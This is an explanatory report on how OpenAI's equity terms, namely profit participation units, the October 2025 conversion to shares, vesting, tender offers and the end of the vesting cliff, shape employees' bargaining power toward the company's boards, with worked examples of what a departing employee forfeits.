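# How vesting, share sales and the 2025 share conversion affect OpenAI employees' bargaining power

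## Who controls OpenAI and why its staff matter to the board

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to fund larger-scale research, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has controlled that business throughout. The business's employees receive much of their pay as equity, which rises or falls in value with the company. The nonprofit's directors are responsible for the mission, and until late 2025 they could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority.

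On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff then threatened to quit unless the directors resigned. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes the reversal to the employee revolt and pressure from investors, while the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) cites pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor. It is therefore debatable how much the staff contributed to the reversal. On either account, the directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

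### The board's powers before October 2025

Under OpenAI's old structure, the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees, Microsoft and other minority investors, as Fortune (2023) reported from a map of the corporate structure. Investors had a claim on profits but no influence over the board.

The board had six seats. Directors could remove any other director, including the chair, at any time and without cause, according to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI's Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a repost of a WIRED article. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors used this power in November 2023. The four needed nobody else's consent, and investors learned of the decision afterward.

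### The board's powers now

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization, a restructuring of its ownership. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its owners. Staff and investors now hold shares in the Group. The Foundation and the Group each have their own board.

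The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can replace them at any time. It holds these rights through a special class of shares, Class N, on terms OpenAI accepted in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that OpenAI made the same commitment to Delaware, its legal home. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

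Only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, but other shareholders can vote to remove them. Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), pointed out that the Group's charter lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. (Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, who had opposed the original restructuring plan.) Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

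In practice this gives employees very little power. When the recapitalization closed, OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at 26 per cent and Microsoft's at roughly 27 per cent, with current and former employees and investors holding the other 47 per cent. If each share carries one vote on removal, opponents of the Foundation could gather at most 74 per cent of the votes. They would need about nine-tenths of those to reach two-thirds, which they could not do without Microsoft. Any influence employees have over directors therefore comes from their work rather than their votes as shareholders.

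Dismissing the chief executive has become harder and now takes the votes of two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors, according to a court filing described in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (*OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, 2026). The filing came from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who sued the company and lost. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Schizer also called choosing and evaluating the chief executive a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board, and said it is appropriate to discharge one who is not advancing the mission. His opinion of OpenAI's conduct deserves some caution because Musk's side called him, but the voting rule is recorded in the bylaws.

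How the rule would work depends on who sits on each board, and the two boards have nearly the same members. The Foundation has eleven directors, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page critical of the company. Nine of them also sit on the Group's board, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both. The OpenAI Foundation announced in July 2026 that two of the nine, the bank chief executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, would join both boards. The two who serve only on the Foundation's board are Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board in September 2026. Both attend the Group's board as observers without a vote, according to the Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment.

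On those numbers the Group has nine voting directors, eight of them non-employees. Six of the eight would have to vote to dismiss the chief executive, so three could prevent it. If the Foundation's board still decides by simple majority, six of its eleven members might be able to get around this by replacing reluctant Group directors with ones willing to vote for dismissal. Two of those six votes could come from Kolter and Christiano, but the other four would have to come from people who also sit on the Group's board. Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation's power to hire and fire the directors who serve on both boards means almost nothing if they are loyal mainly to the company.

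A stock market listing might again change how OpenAI is controlled. The company filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026 without settling on a date (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Not For Private Gain (2026) has since asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights will survive a listing. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation must give the state's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to any charter change that would remove its sole right to appoint directors.

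### What it would mean to back the board

In 2023 the nonprofit board was clearly on one side and the chief executive and his staff on the other. Today "the board" could mean the Group's outside directors, voting to dismiss Altman, or the Foundation's directors, replacing members of the Group's board who refuse to act. A dispute could also be about a product, without anyone losing their position. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

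The last of these has already happened in a mild form. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. Employees did not have to take sides, but they might have to if the committee requested a long delay to a flagship product.

An employee could back the board against management mostly by staying at work, carrying out the directors' decision, and declining to sign the next letter that threatens a walkout. A bolder employee might threaten to quit unless management complied with the board. Making that threat would be much harder than staying at work.

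The directors need that support because they serve part-time and cannot run the company themselves. As of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the Group, and the Foundation had no chief executive of its own. A board that has just dismissed the management still needs thousands of people to train the models and keep the products running. It also has more money at stake than before, because the Foundation's shares in the Group were worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization and nearly $200 billion by September 2026. A mass departure would damage this endowment, which is meant to pay for the Foundation's charitable work.

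### The equity terms

Five terms describe how employees come to own equity and turn it into money. The figures in the examples are invented.

A *grant* is an award of equity that the employee earns over time. For example, a company might grant a new engineer 4,800 shares on joining.

*Vesting* is the schedule by which the engineer comes to own her granted shares as she continues to work. If the 4,800 shares vest evenly over four years, she gains 100 each month. If she resigns after thirty months, she keeps 3,000 and gives up the other 1,800.

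A *vesting cliff* is a period at the start of a job when nothing vests. With a twelve-month cliff, the engineer gets no shares if she leaves in month eleven, but receives 1,200 at once if she stays to the end of month twelve.

*Liquidity* is the ability to turn equity into cash at a known price. A shareholder in a listed company can look up the price and sell within minutes. OpenAI is still private, so its shares have no public market. An engineer at a private company might own 3,000 shares that investors value at $100 each and still be unable to sell them to pay a deposit on a flat.

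In a *tender offer*, the company arranges for eligible holders to sell a limited amount of equity at a fixed price. If the price is $100 and each person may sell up to 1,000 shares, the engineer can receive up to $100,000 before tax. She keeps her other 2,000 vested shares and waits until the company chooses to hold another offer.

### Bargaining power

Bargaining power here means employees' ability to change what a board or management does by threatening to leave. The threat is strong when the employee would lose little by leaving, the company would lose a lot, and the board or management believes the employee would really go.

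These conditions can conflict. The researcher whose departure would hurt the company most likely has the largest unvested grant, and because management knows the grant's exact size, a threat to leave is harder to believe. A junior engineer with a small grant and a rival's offer can make a believable threat, but the company can probably manage without that engineer.

One employee's threat to leave rarely changes what a company with thousands of employees does. If the company refuses and the employee leaves, it hires someone else and its share price stays the same. The employee loses the unvested part of the grant, while the vested part keeps its value.

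When most of the staff threaten to leave together, the company cannot replace them quickly enough, and its value would collapse if they left. But the employees own part of that value. Their vested shares would fall too, so a walkout would cost each of them more than resigning alone would. On its face, this should make the collective threat less believable.

A threat to resign together can still be believable, because each person's choice depends on what the others do. An employee who expects most colleagues to leave has little reason to stay to protect unvested shares in an emptied company. An employee who expects the board to give way can sign a letter at almost no risk, since nobody will then have to resign. Both expectations grow stronger as more people sign, which makes signing safer. The same mechanism can work against the organisers. If only a third of the staff sign, the rest can infer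 that their jobs and shares will probably still be there next month. A collective threat therefore tends to be either overwhelming or weak, and small changes in what each person stands to lose could determine which.

Employees can lose equity value in two ways. *Forfeiture* is the equity value an employee gives up by leaving, mainly the unvested part of their grants. *Exposure* is the value an employee loses if the company's share price falls, whether they stay or leave.

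Employees who stay despite opposing a board decision forfeit no shares, but the decision may still affect what their shares are worth. If they resign in protest, they lose their unvested shares, and the decision can still affect the value of any vested shares they haven't sold. Since November 2023, OpenAI has changed the equity its staff hold, the terms for keeping it and their opportunities to sell it. Which of these potential losses have changed, and do the changes favour staff or the board?

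## What staff own: profit participation units and the shares that replaced them

Until October 2025, OpenAI gave employees *profit participation units* (PPUs) instead of stock. Each PPU was a contractual claim on part of the company's future profits. The business was a limited liability company with limits on what anyone could earn from it, and it had no ordinary shares to give. The October recapitalization replaced the units with shares in OpenAI Group, which changed what departing employees keep and what some of them forfeit.

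### What a unit paid

A PPU entitled its holder to a percentage of OpenAI's profits, but OpenAI had no profits and in 2024 looked likely to lose as much as $5 billion, as Raines noted in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, citing The Information. An ordinary share in an unprofitable company can still be valuable because the company might find a buyer or list on a stock market, as Uber did before it had ever made a profit. A PPU would pay nothing if OpenAI never made a profit, so a holder who expected that could get money for it only by selling it to someone more optimistic.

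Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes an early tender offer in which investors bought units directly from employees. But OpenAI decided when such sales happened and who could take part, according to Levels.fyi, a website that collects data on technology workers' pay.

Raines quotes the main terms from Levels.fyi. Units vested over four years, a quarter each year, and employees paid nothing for them. In job offers, OpenAI valued the units at the latest price investors had paid for employees' units. A candidate offered $2 million in PPUs was therefore relying on a price from a sale that OpenAI had arranged and limited in size. If every employee had tried to sell at once, the price might have been much lower.

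Staff reportedly had to hold units for two years before selling any. The terms Raines quotes don't include this rule, so it may have applied to particular sales rather than to the units. The unit documents also let OpenAI cancel vested units in some circumstances, which caused a public dispute in 2024.

### How a unit differed from options and stock

Technology companies usually pay staff in stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once the unit vests. Like RSUs, profit participation units (PPUs) cost the employee nothing, but they did not deliver a share when they vested.

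| | What the holder has | What the employee pays | Vote | Limit on gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share | Part-ownership of the company | Nothing, if the company grants it | Usually | None |
| Stock option | A right to buy a share at a fixed price | The fixed price | Only after buying the share | None |
| RSU | A promise of a share on vesting | Nothing | Only after receiving the share | None |
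| PPU | A contractual claim on future profits | Nothing | None | Reportedly ten times the value at grant |

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 when an employee joins and later rise to $300. An option to buy at $100 is then worth $200, and an RSU is worth $300 when it vests. If the price instead falls to $80, an option that must be used that day is worthless, while the RSU is still worth $80. A PPU would have tracked the RSU's value in both cases, provided that OpenAI was holding a sale and investors wanted to buy.

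Raines compares PPUs to profits interests, which limited liability companies sometimes offer as pay. These often entitle the holder only to profits above a set threshold. Levels.fyi described all PPUs as having the same value, which suggests that OpenAI did not set a separate threshold for each grant. Otherwise a unit from 2019 and one from 2024 would have been worth different amounts.

Some press reports from 2024 nevertheless refer to OpenAI employees' "restricted stock units", probably using the familiar name loosely. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage Raines quotes, wrote that year of OpenAI "stockholders" negotiating to sell their "shares", when the company had no conventional stock. *OpenAI August 2025 Retention Bonus Structure*, a set of anonymous notes on a staff bonus, lists PPUs among the forms in which employees could take the bonus. The notes are weak evidence alone, but they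 fit Raines's account, and both suggest that OpenAI was still granting PPUs until shortly before the recapitalization. OpenAI may also have granted something it called an RSU that would turn into PPUs on vesting.

### The cap on gains

OpenAI capped investors' and employees' profits when it created its for-profit arm in 2019, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. Investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, according to the economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete. Levels.fyi reported that staff had a much lower cap of ten times a PPU's original value, so an employee with a $2 million grant could never sell it for more than $20 million.

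OpenAI grew fast enough for the tenfold cap to matter. The recapitalization valued the company at about $500 billion. If the price of a unit had risen in line with the company's value, any unit granted when OpenAI was worth less than $50 billion would have stopped gaining value by then. The actual threshold was somewhat lower, because some of the increase in the company's value came from new money rather than a higher unit price. For an employee who joined in October 2024, when investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, the cap would have mattered only once the company was worth nearly $1.6 trillion.

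The cap therefore affected the longest-serving staff most. Once their units reached it, they could gain nothing from further growth, though they could still lose money if the company's value fell far enough.

This cap is hard to reconcile with Levels.fyi's statement that all units had the same value. A unit that has nearly reached its limit should sell for less than a new one with room to grow. Investors may have ignored the cap because they expected OpenAI to remove it, or the cap may have worked differently than Levels.fyi described.

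### Whether sales counted as wages

Advisers disagree about whether the United States taxed the money employees received for their units as wages or as capital gains, meaning profit from selling something they owned. Employees owed income tax at the ordinary rates on wages, but the rate on capital gains could be much lower.

VestedGrant's *The OpenAI PPU (Profit Participation Unit)* supports the first view. According to this little-known advice site, OpenAI structured its 2024 sales as wage payments because a PPU was deferred pay rather than property. VestedGrant estimated that, compared with capital-gains treatment, this added about 17 to 22 percentage points of tax, so an employee who sold $1 million of units would have kept $170,000 to $220,000 less. The anonymous notes on the August 2025 bonus contradict this by listing long-term capital-gains tax among the advantages of choosing PPUs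 over cash.

The tax treatment depends on what the unit legally was. Selling a true ownership interest in a limited liability company usually produces a capital gain, while cashing in a promise of future pay produces wages. VestedGrant's account is more convincing for the 2024 sales because it describes what OpenAI did in a particular year and gives a reason, but it doesn't settle the question. VestedGrant's *OpenAI PPU Holder*, a case study of an engineer who joined in 2023, found no clear precedent for taxing PPUs and advised holders to ask the company before each sale how it would treat the payment.

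The conversion made the tax treatment of employees' equity more familiar, but they still owe wage tax. When an employee receives a share from an RSU, its value at that point counts as wages, and only later growth can be a capital gain. *Know what's at stake with your OpenAI equity*, a guide for OpenAI staff by the wealth manager Aspiriant, warns that the tax on PPUs and RSUs may differ significantly. Two employees whose equity is worth the same before tax could therefore have quite different amounts of cash to live on after resigning.

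### What the recapitalization did to the units

In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", as Obsolete recorded. He called this a change of structure, not a sale. The recapitalization that October carried out the plan, making PPU holders shareholders in OpenAI Group and removing the caps for staff and investors.

OpenAI's public description of the new structure does not give an exchange rate between units and shares or mention vesting. Each employee's vesting schedule most likely carried over, so someone halfway through a four-year grant of units would have been halfway through a four-year grant of shares after the conversion. Altman's insistence that the restructuring was not a sale fits that reading, since some companies promise staff that unvested equity will vest early if the company is sold. Vesting everything at once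 would also have removed one of OpenAI's main means of keeping employees.

Whether staff came out ahead depends on how well OpenAI does. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had a direct stake of about 2 per cent, according to 2023 reporting cited in Not For Private Gain, and a right to all profits above the caps. It now has a 26 per cent stake and no special claim on very large profits. Because the nonprofit's stake is larger, staff and investors may receive a smaller fraction than before if OpenAI has only moderate success. They receive far more if it has enormous success, because they keep gains that would have gone to the nonprofit.

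Critics consider this a very bad bargain for the nonprofit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and cited an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the old caps totaled only about $272 billion. At the recapitalization, shareholders other than the Foundation held about $370 billion in shares. The comparison is rough, because Levine made his estimate about a year earlier, later investors had raised the total, and Mowshowitz thought the estimate was low at the time. Still, it suggests that removing the caps was already worth a lot to shareholders in 2025.

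Employees were among those who gained, which could affect how they would respond to a board that tried to restore the caps or return part of the company's value to the Foundation. Directors who did so would now be taking money from the staff whose support they needed.

Under the new structure, the Foundation holds a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Those shares would reduce everyone else's percentage. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many there would be, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation's rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. The warrant would limit employees' gains much less than the old cap did, since they would keep most of any gain beyond tenfold.

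Elon Musk asked a federal court to undo the conversion, but in May 2026 the judge dismissed his case after a jury found that he had sued too late, O'Brien reported. The dismissal made employees' shares more secure, though the jury's finding did not settle whether the conversion had been proper.

### Who owns how much

Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI at the recapitalization "on an as-converted diluted basis", according to the joint statement that Sherwood News quoted. Such a count treats investors' convertible shares as already converted to common stock, and usually includes shares that the company has promised but not yet delivered.

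OpenAI reports a combined stake of 47 per cent for staff and other investors, without a separate figure for staff. According to some reports, current and former employees held about 26 per cent. If that is right, their stake was as large as the Foundation's and worth around $130 billion, and investors other than Microsoft held about 21 per cent.

These percentages have since fallen through dilution: when a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and said it expected more investors to join (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). By June its valuation was $852 billion. If the whole increase was payment for new shares, every earlier holder's percentage fell by about a seventh.

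| Holder | At the recapitalization | Estimate after the 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% |
| Microsoft | About 27% | 23% |
| Current and former employees and earlier investors | 47% | 40% |
| Investors who bought new shares in 2026 | None | 14% |

The estimates in the right-hand column leave out new grants to staff, the Foundation's warrant and any other shares OpenAI issued between the two dates, but they fit the one later figure available. A 22 per cent stake in a company worth $852 billion comes to about $190 billion, and Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. On the same assumptions, the reported employee share would have fallen from 26 to about 22 per cent.

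Dilution reduced employees' percentage of the company but did not make them poorer. The company's value, excluding the new money, was 46 per cent higher than at the recapitalization, so an employee who kept the same shares had considerably more to lose if the price fell.

OpenAI says all its owners hold the same type of stock, which grows in proportion to the company's value. But its founding charter authorises about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Investors in private companies usually hold preferred shares, which often entitle them to their money back before common shareholders receive anything if the company closes or is sold for a low price. Employees usually hold common shares. If OpenAI follows this pattern, the difference hardly matters while the company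 is worth hundreds of billions, but in a collapse like the one staff threatened in 2023, employees could lose a larger part of their equity than investors would.

### Whether shares give staff a say over the board

Employees who became shareholders gained no say in appointing the people who run the company. That power remains the Foundation's alone. Not For Private Gain reported no known amendments to the charter as of September 2026, so this had not changed since the conversion.

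Whether employees have a say in removing directors is less clear, because their shares may not carry a vote. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the company needs the Foundation's approval to create new stock that votes on the election of directors. The exception is Class B common stock, which OpenAI can authorise in larger amounts, or issue to pay for an acquisition, without that approval. This exception would serve no purpose if Class B shares never voted on directors, so it seems to imply that they can. Mowshowitz, however, takes it to mean that Class B shares cannot vote.

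One possible explanation is that Class B shares count towards removing directors but not appointing them. Delaware law ordinarily gives the power to remove directors to the shareholders who can vote in director elections, so the drafters may have needed to treat Class B as voting stock. The agreement does not specify which class employees hold. Unvested RSUs would carry no vote in any case, because the employee does not yet own the shares.

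Even if employees' vested shares carry a vote on removing directors, staff would need Microsoft's help to remove a director the Foundation supported. The 2026 funding did not change that.

Staff votes could matter more in defending a director. If current and former employees hold 22 per cent, Microsoft and the other investors together have about 55 per cent, short of the two-thirds needed for removal. To remove a safety-minded director, investors would need some employees to join them. Employees who wanted to protect that director could vote no or abstain without risking their jobs or unvested equity. This depends on the reported 26 per cent being right, and on many former employees, some of whom now work for competitors, siding with the Foundation.

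### Who can sue

Shares also carry a limited right to sue directors. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires those suing to own, together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they must own either 2 per cent or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

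At a valuation of $852 billion, 2 per cent of OpenAI is worth about $17 billion. To reach that, employees would have to combine about a tenth of the stock that current and former staff are thought to own. After a listing, one long-serving engineer with $2 million in vested shares could qualify alone.

Only shares that employees own count towards the minimum holding needed to sue over a decision, so unvested equity and shares they have sold don't count. Someone who resigns over a decision can sell vested shares to have money to live on and to protect themselves from a fall in the price, but if they sell too many, they lose the right to sue over that decision.

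Winning would be difficult even for shareholders who met the minimum. Delaware law protects directors who were informed, had no personal interest in the matter and reached a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. OpenAI describes the Group as "required to advance its stated mission". Mowshowitz replies that in practice such a company is free to consider wider interests but is not obliged to do anything beyond maximising profit. He overstates the legal position, because the statute does require directors to balance the three interests. But directors have so much room for judgment, and so few people can sue, that he may be close to right about what happens in practice.

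Shareholders could also use their right to sue against a board that put the mission first, arguing that the directors had given too little weight to the share price. That argument should fail if the decision concerned safety or security, where the Group's directors may consider only the mission, but it might be stronger in a dispute over, say, military contracts or advertising. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also intervene, without owning shares, if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties.

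### What conversion changed for someone leaving

The engineer in the earlier example resigned with 3,000 of her 4,800 shares vested. If OpenAI had originally granted her 4,800 PPUs at $100 each and the price had since risen to $300, she would keep equity worth $900,000 and forfeit $540,000, whether she held PPUs or the shares that replaced them.

The equity she keeps is now more secure. Her PPUs depended on an unusual contract, on OpenAI eventually making a profit, and on the company's willingness to let her sell. As a shareholder she owns part of a Delaware corporation, and courts have long experience with disputes over such shares, though a grant agreement can still attach conditions. OpenAI can also list its shares on a stock market, and O'Brien described the reorganisation as having paved the way for that.

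The difference becomes much larger if the price rises to $1,500, fifteen times its starting level. With a tenfold cap, each unit would have stopped at $1,000, so she would have left with $3 million and forfeited $1.8 million. With shares, she leaves with $4.5 million and forfeits $2.7 million. Removing the cap makes her richer, but it also increases the amount she forfeits by resigning by $900,000. A stock market listing would eventually let her sell the 3,000 vested shares without waiting for OpenAI to arrange a sale, but she would still forfeit the other 1,800 on the day she left.

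## Unvested equity: what an employee forfeits by leaving

The engineer who resigned with 1,800 unvested shares lost all of them, but she may have lost more than that, or less. OpenAI would probably have granted her more equity had she stayed, and her next employer may have paid her something to make up for what she left behind. A fuller calculation has four terms:

> Cost of leaving = unvested equity at today's price + later grants forgone + risk to vested equity − what a new employer pays to replace these

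*Unvested equity* is usually the largest term and the easiest to work out. It equals the number of shares still to vest multiplied by the current price, not the price on the day of the grant. For a private company, the current price comes from the latest funding round or share sale, so it may be months old.

*Later grants forgone* are the awards an employee would have received by staying. Companies often give existing staff new grants before the old ones finish vesting, so that they always have some unvested equity. The size of these future grants is uncertain. *OpenAI gives some employees a ‘special’ multimillion-dollar bonus*, a Verge article reposted by Digitpatrox, reports that Altman told staff in August 2025 that OpenAI intended to "keep increasing comp" as the company did better. Because this intention is not a contract, a cautious employee would discount any increase they expect from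 it.

*Risk to vested equity* is the chance that the company takes back shares the employee has already earned, multiplied by the value of those shares. It is close to zero at most companies, but staff leaving OpenAI in 2024 had reason to think theirs was higher.

A new employer's pay includes signing bonuses and new equity grants. Unvested equity and a new employer's grant are both pay for work the employee hasn't done yet, so the fair comparison is between what each would provide over the same months.

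Exposure does not appear in the formula, because an employee bears it whether she goes or stays.

### A $2 million grant after eighteen months

Suppose OpenAI grants a researcher $2 million in equity that vests evenly over four years, and she leaves after 18 months. The sum is plausible. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) cites Tim Tully of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, who said start-ups on their fourth big funding round grant research scientists $2 million to $4 million.

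If an employee's $2 million grant vests evenly over 48 months, 37.5 per cent of it has vested after 18 months. If she leaves then, she forfeits the other 62.5 per cent, worth $1.25 million at the grant price. If the share price has tripled since she joined, she forfeits shares worth $3.75 million and keeps vested shares worth $2.25 million.

Now a rival offers her the same deal she got from OpenAI, $2 million over four years. Over the next 30 months, $1.25 million of that would vest, which would exactly cover her loss if OpenAI's share price had not changed. Because the price has tripled, the offer is $2.5 million short. The rival would have to grant her $6 million over four years or add a $2.5 million signing bonus to close the gap.

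The other terms change the answer less. Suppose she also expects new OpenAI grants that would pay her $500,000 over those 30 months, and sees a 2 per cent chance of losing her vested shares, an expected loss of $45,000. Leaving then costs her about $3.05 million if she takes the $2 million offer. With the $6 million offer it costs $545,000, which she might accept for a better job or a clearer conscience. If the rival offers enough, the cost is negative and she gains financially by leaving.

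### Why a rising price holds people

She joined for equity worth $500,000 a year, and the same grant now earns her $1.5 million a year, though her skills may be no rarer than before. This growth makes nearly every other employer's offer uncompetitive, because a rival would have to pay the going rate for someone like her plus another $1 million a year for two and a half years.

Vesting has the opposite effect, because each month she has fewer unvested shares to lose. With 30 months to go, one-thirtieth of them vest in the next month. If the price rises by more than about 3.4 per cent in that month, her remaining unvested shares will be worth more at the end of it than all her unvested shares were at the start. The threshold is about 2.1 per cent for someone on the first day of a four-year grant and 20 per cent for someone with six months left. Rapid growth therefore discourages recent recruits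 from leaving much more than it discourages people near the end of a grant, unless the company has given those people new grants.

OpenAI's share price has risen quickly enough for this to matter, though more slowly than its headline valuation. Goldman (2024) reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was buying staff equity at $210 a share when the company was valued at $157 billion. The funding round in early 2025 priced a share at $274 and the company at $300 billion, according to Digitpatrox. The valuation nearly doubled, while the share price rose by 30 per cent. New investment and newly issued shares account for at least some of the difference. An employee who judged her grant by the headline valuation would have badly overestimated its value.

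No later share price is public. If the price rose in proportion to the company's value, first to $500 billion at the recapitalization and then to $730 billion, excluding the new investment, in February 2026, equity granted at $210 had roughly tripled in fourteen months. Shares issued during that period would make the true increase somewhat smaller.

OpenAI was still using a valuation of $852 billion when it bought shares from staff in August 2026 (Webrazzi, 2026, *OpenAI, çalışanların elindeki 7 milyar dolarlık hisseyi satın aldı*). By October it was reportedly seeking new money at about $1.4 trillion (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). A round at that level would make employees' existing unvested shares worth roughly 60 per cent more.

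Conversely, if the share price halves, so does the amount a resigning employee forfeits, so staff become easiest to hire away when the company is already in trouble. A board decision that frightens investors would weaken one of the main reasons staff stay.

### What OpenAI pays

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. Berber Jin and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal took the figure from financial data that OpenAI had shown investors, and Low (2026), *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Tech Startup In History*, reproduced their report. Using data from Equilar, which tracks executive pay, they found that OpenAI's average was about 34 times that of 18 large technology companies in the year before each went public, after adjusting for inflation. This implies that those companies averaged around $44,000 per employee.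 OpenAI's average was also more than seven times what Google had disclosed for 2003.

| Company | Stock-based pay as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (projected) | 46% |
| Palantir, year before listing | 33% |
| Google, year before listing | 15% |
| Facebook, year before listing | 6% |
| Average of the earlier companies | About 6% |

The ratio had been even higher in 2024, when stock-based pay rose more than fivefold to $4.4 billion, or 119 per cent of revenue, according to The Information. OpenAI told investors to expect the ratio to fall below 10 per cent by the end of the decade, but only because it expected revenue to rise sharply. The Journal reported that OpenAI planned to increase stock-based pay by about $3 billion a year through 2030, which would take the annual total from $6 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion. Employees who stay can reasonably expect further grants,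 though how much of the total would go to current staff depends on how many more people OpenAI hires.

The $1.5 million is a yearly cost averaged across employees, not the size of a typical grant or the amount a typical employee would forfeit. Someone whose equity vests at $1.5 million a year, with two and a half years left, would forfeit $3.75 million by leaving, the same as the researcher in the example. NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation* cautions that averages can hide wide differences between employees. A few researchers with very large grants could raise the average far above what most staff receive.

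Accounts filed in Britain give a firmer figure for a small part of the company. Ingham reports that OpenAI's UK subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and recorded £168 million in share-based pay. That is about £1.5 million per person, or around $2 million. Salaries averaged another £794,000. The subsidiary's total staff costs rose from £60.7 million in 2024 to £258 million in 2025. The London office does both research and sales and may not resemble the whole company, but its accounts make the Journal's average look believable, and perhaps low.

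### Rival offers and the August 2025 award

In the summer of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began offering researchers at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. Offers that large exceed almost any employee's unvested equity. More than 20 OpenAI staff went to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. Elon Musk's company xAI also made aggressive offers, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, hired several of OpenAI's technical leaders for her new laboratory, Thinking Machines.

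OpenAI responded in August with what Altman called a "special one-time award" for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its full-time staff. According to Digitpatrox, the most sought-after researchers would get several million dollars each, and engineers would get hundreds of thousands on average. OpenAI would pay the award in quarterly instalments over two years, and each person could choose stock, cash or a mix of both.

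Because the award is paid in instalments, it works as a retention payment. A researcher awarded $4 million would receive $500,000 a quarter. If the payments stop when she leaves, as they normally do with such awards, resigning after a year would cost her $2 million. She would face that forfeiture whether she took the award in cash or stock, but only stock would also expose her to a fall in OpenAI's share price. The extra cost of leaving shrinks with each payment until the award ends, by about August 2027.

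Meta could afford to replace whatever equity people gave up, but it wanted those who could train frontier models. Policy specialists and recruiters get fewer such offers. How much an employee recovers also depends on where they go. A safety researcher who leaves for another leading laboratory may recover everything, while one who leaves for a university, a charity or a government institute will probably recover very little, since those employers have no equity to give. An employee who resigns on principle can therefore lose millions, even if a colleague with an identical grant can join a competitor and lose almost nothing. Someone who wanted to support the board by refusing to work for a defiant management might well prefer a job at a university, charity or government institute.

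### The end of the vesting cliff

OpenAI used to have the industry's usual twelve-month vesting cliff. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the company cut this to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff. xAI had made a similar change that summer.

The table shows whom this helps, using the example of a $2 million grant that vests evenly over 48 months. It gives the value, at the grant price, of the equity an employee would keep after leaving.

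| Leaves after | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $0 | $0 | $208,000 |
| 11 months | $0 | $458,000 | $458,000 |
| 18 months | $750,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| 42 months | $1,750,000 | $1,750,000 | $1,750,000 |

After the first year, the three rules give the same result. Someone who joined in 2022 had passed the cliff long before OpenAI moved it, so removing it did not affect her unvested equity. It could have helped her only by letting any later grants start vesting sooner, if those grants had their own cliffs.

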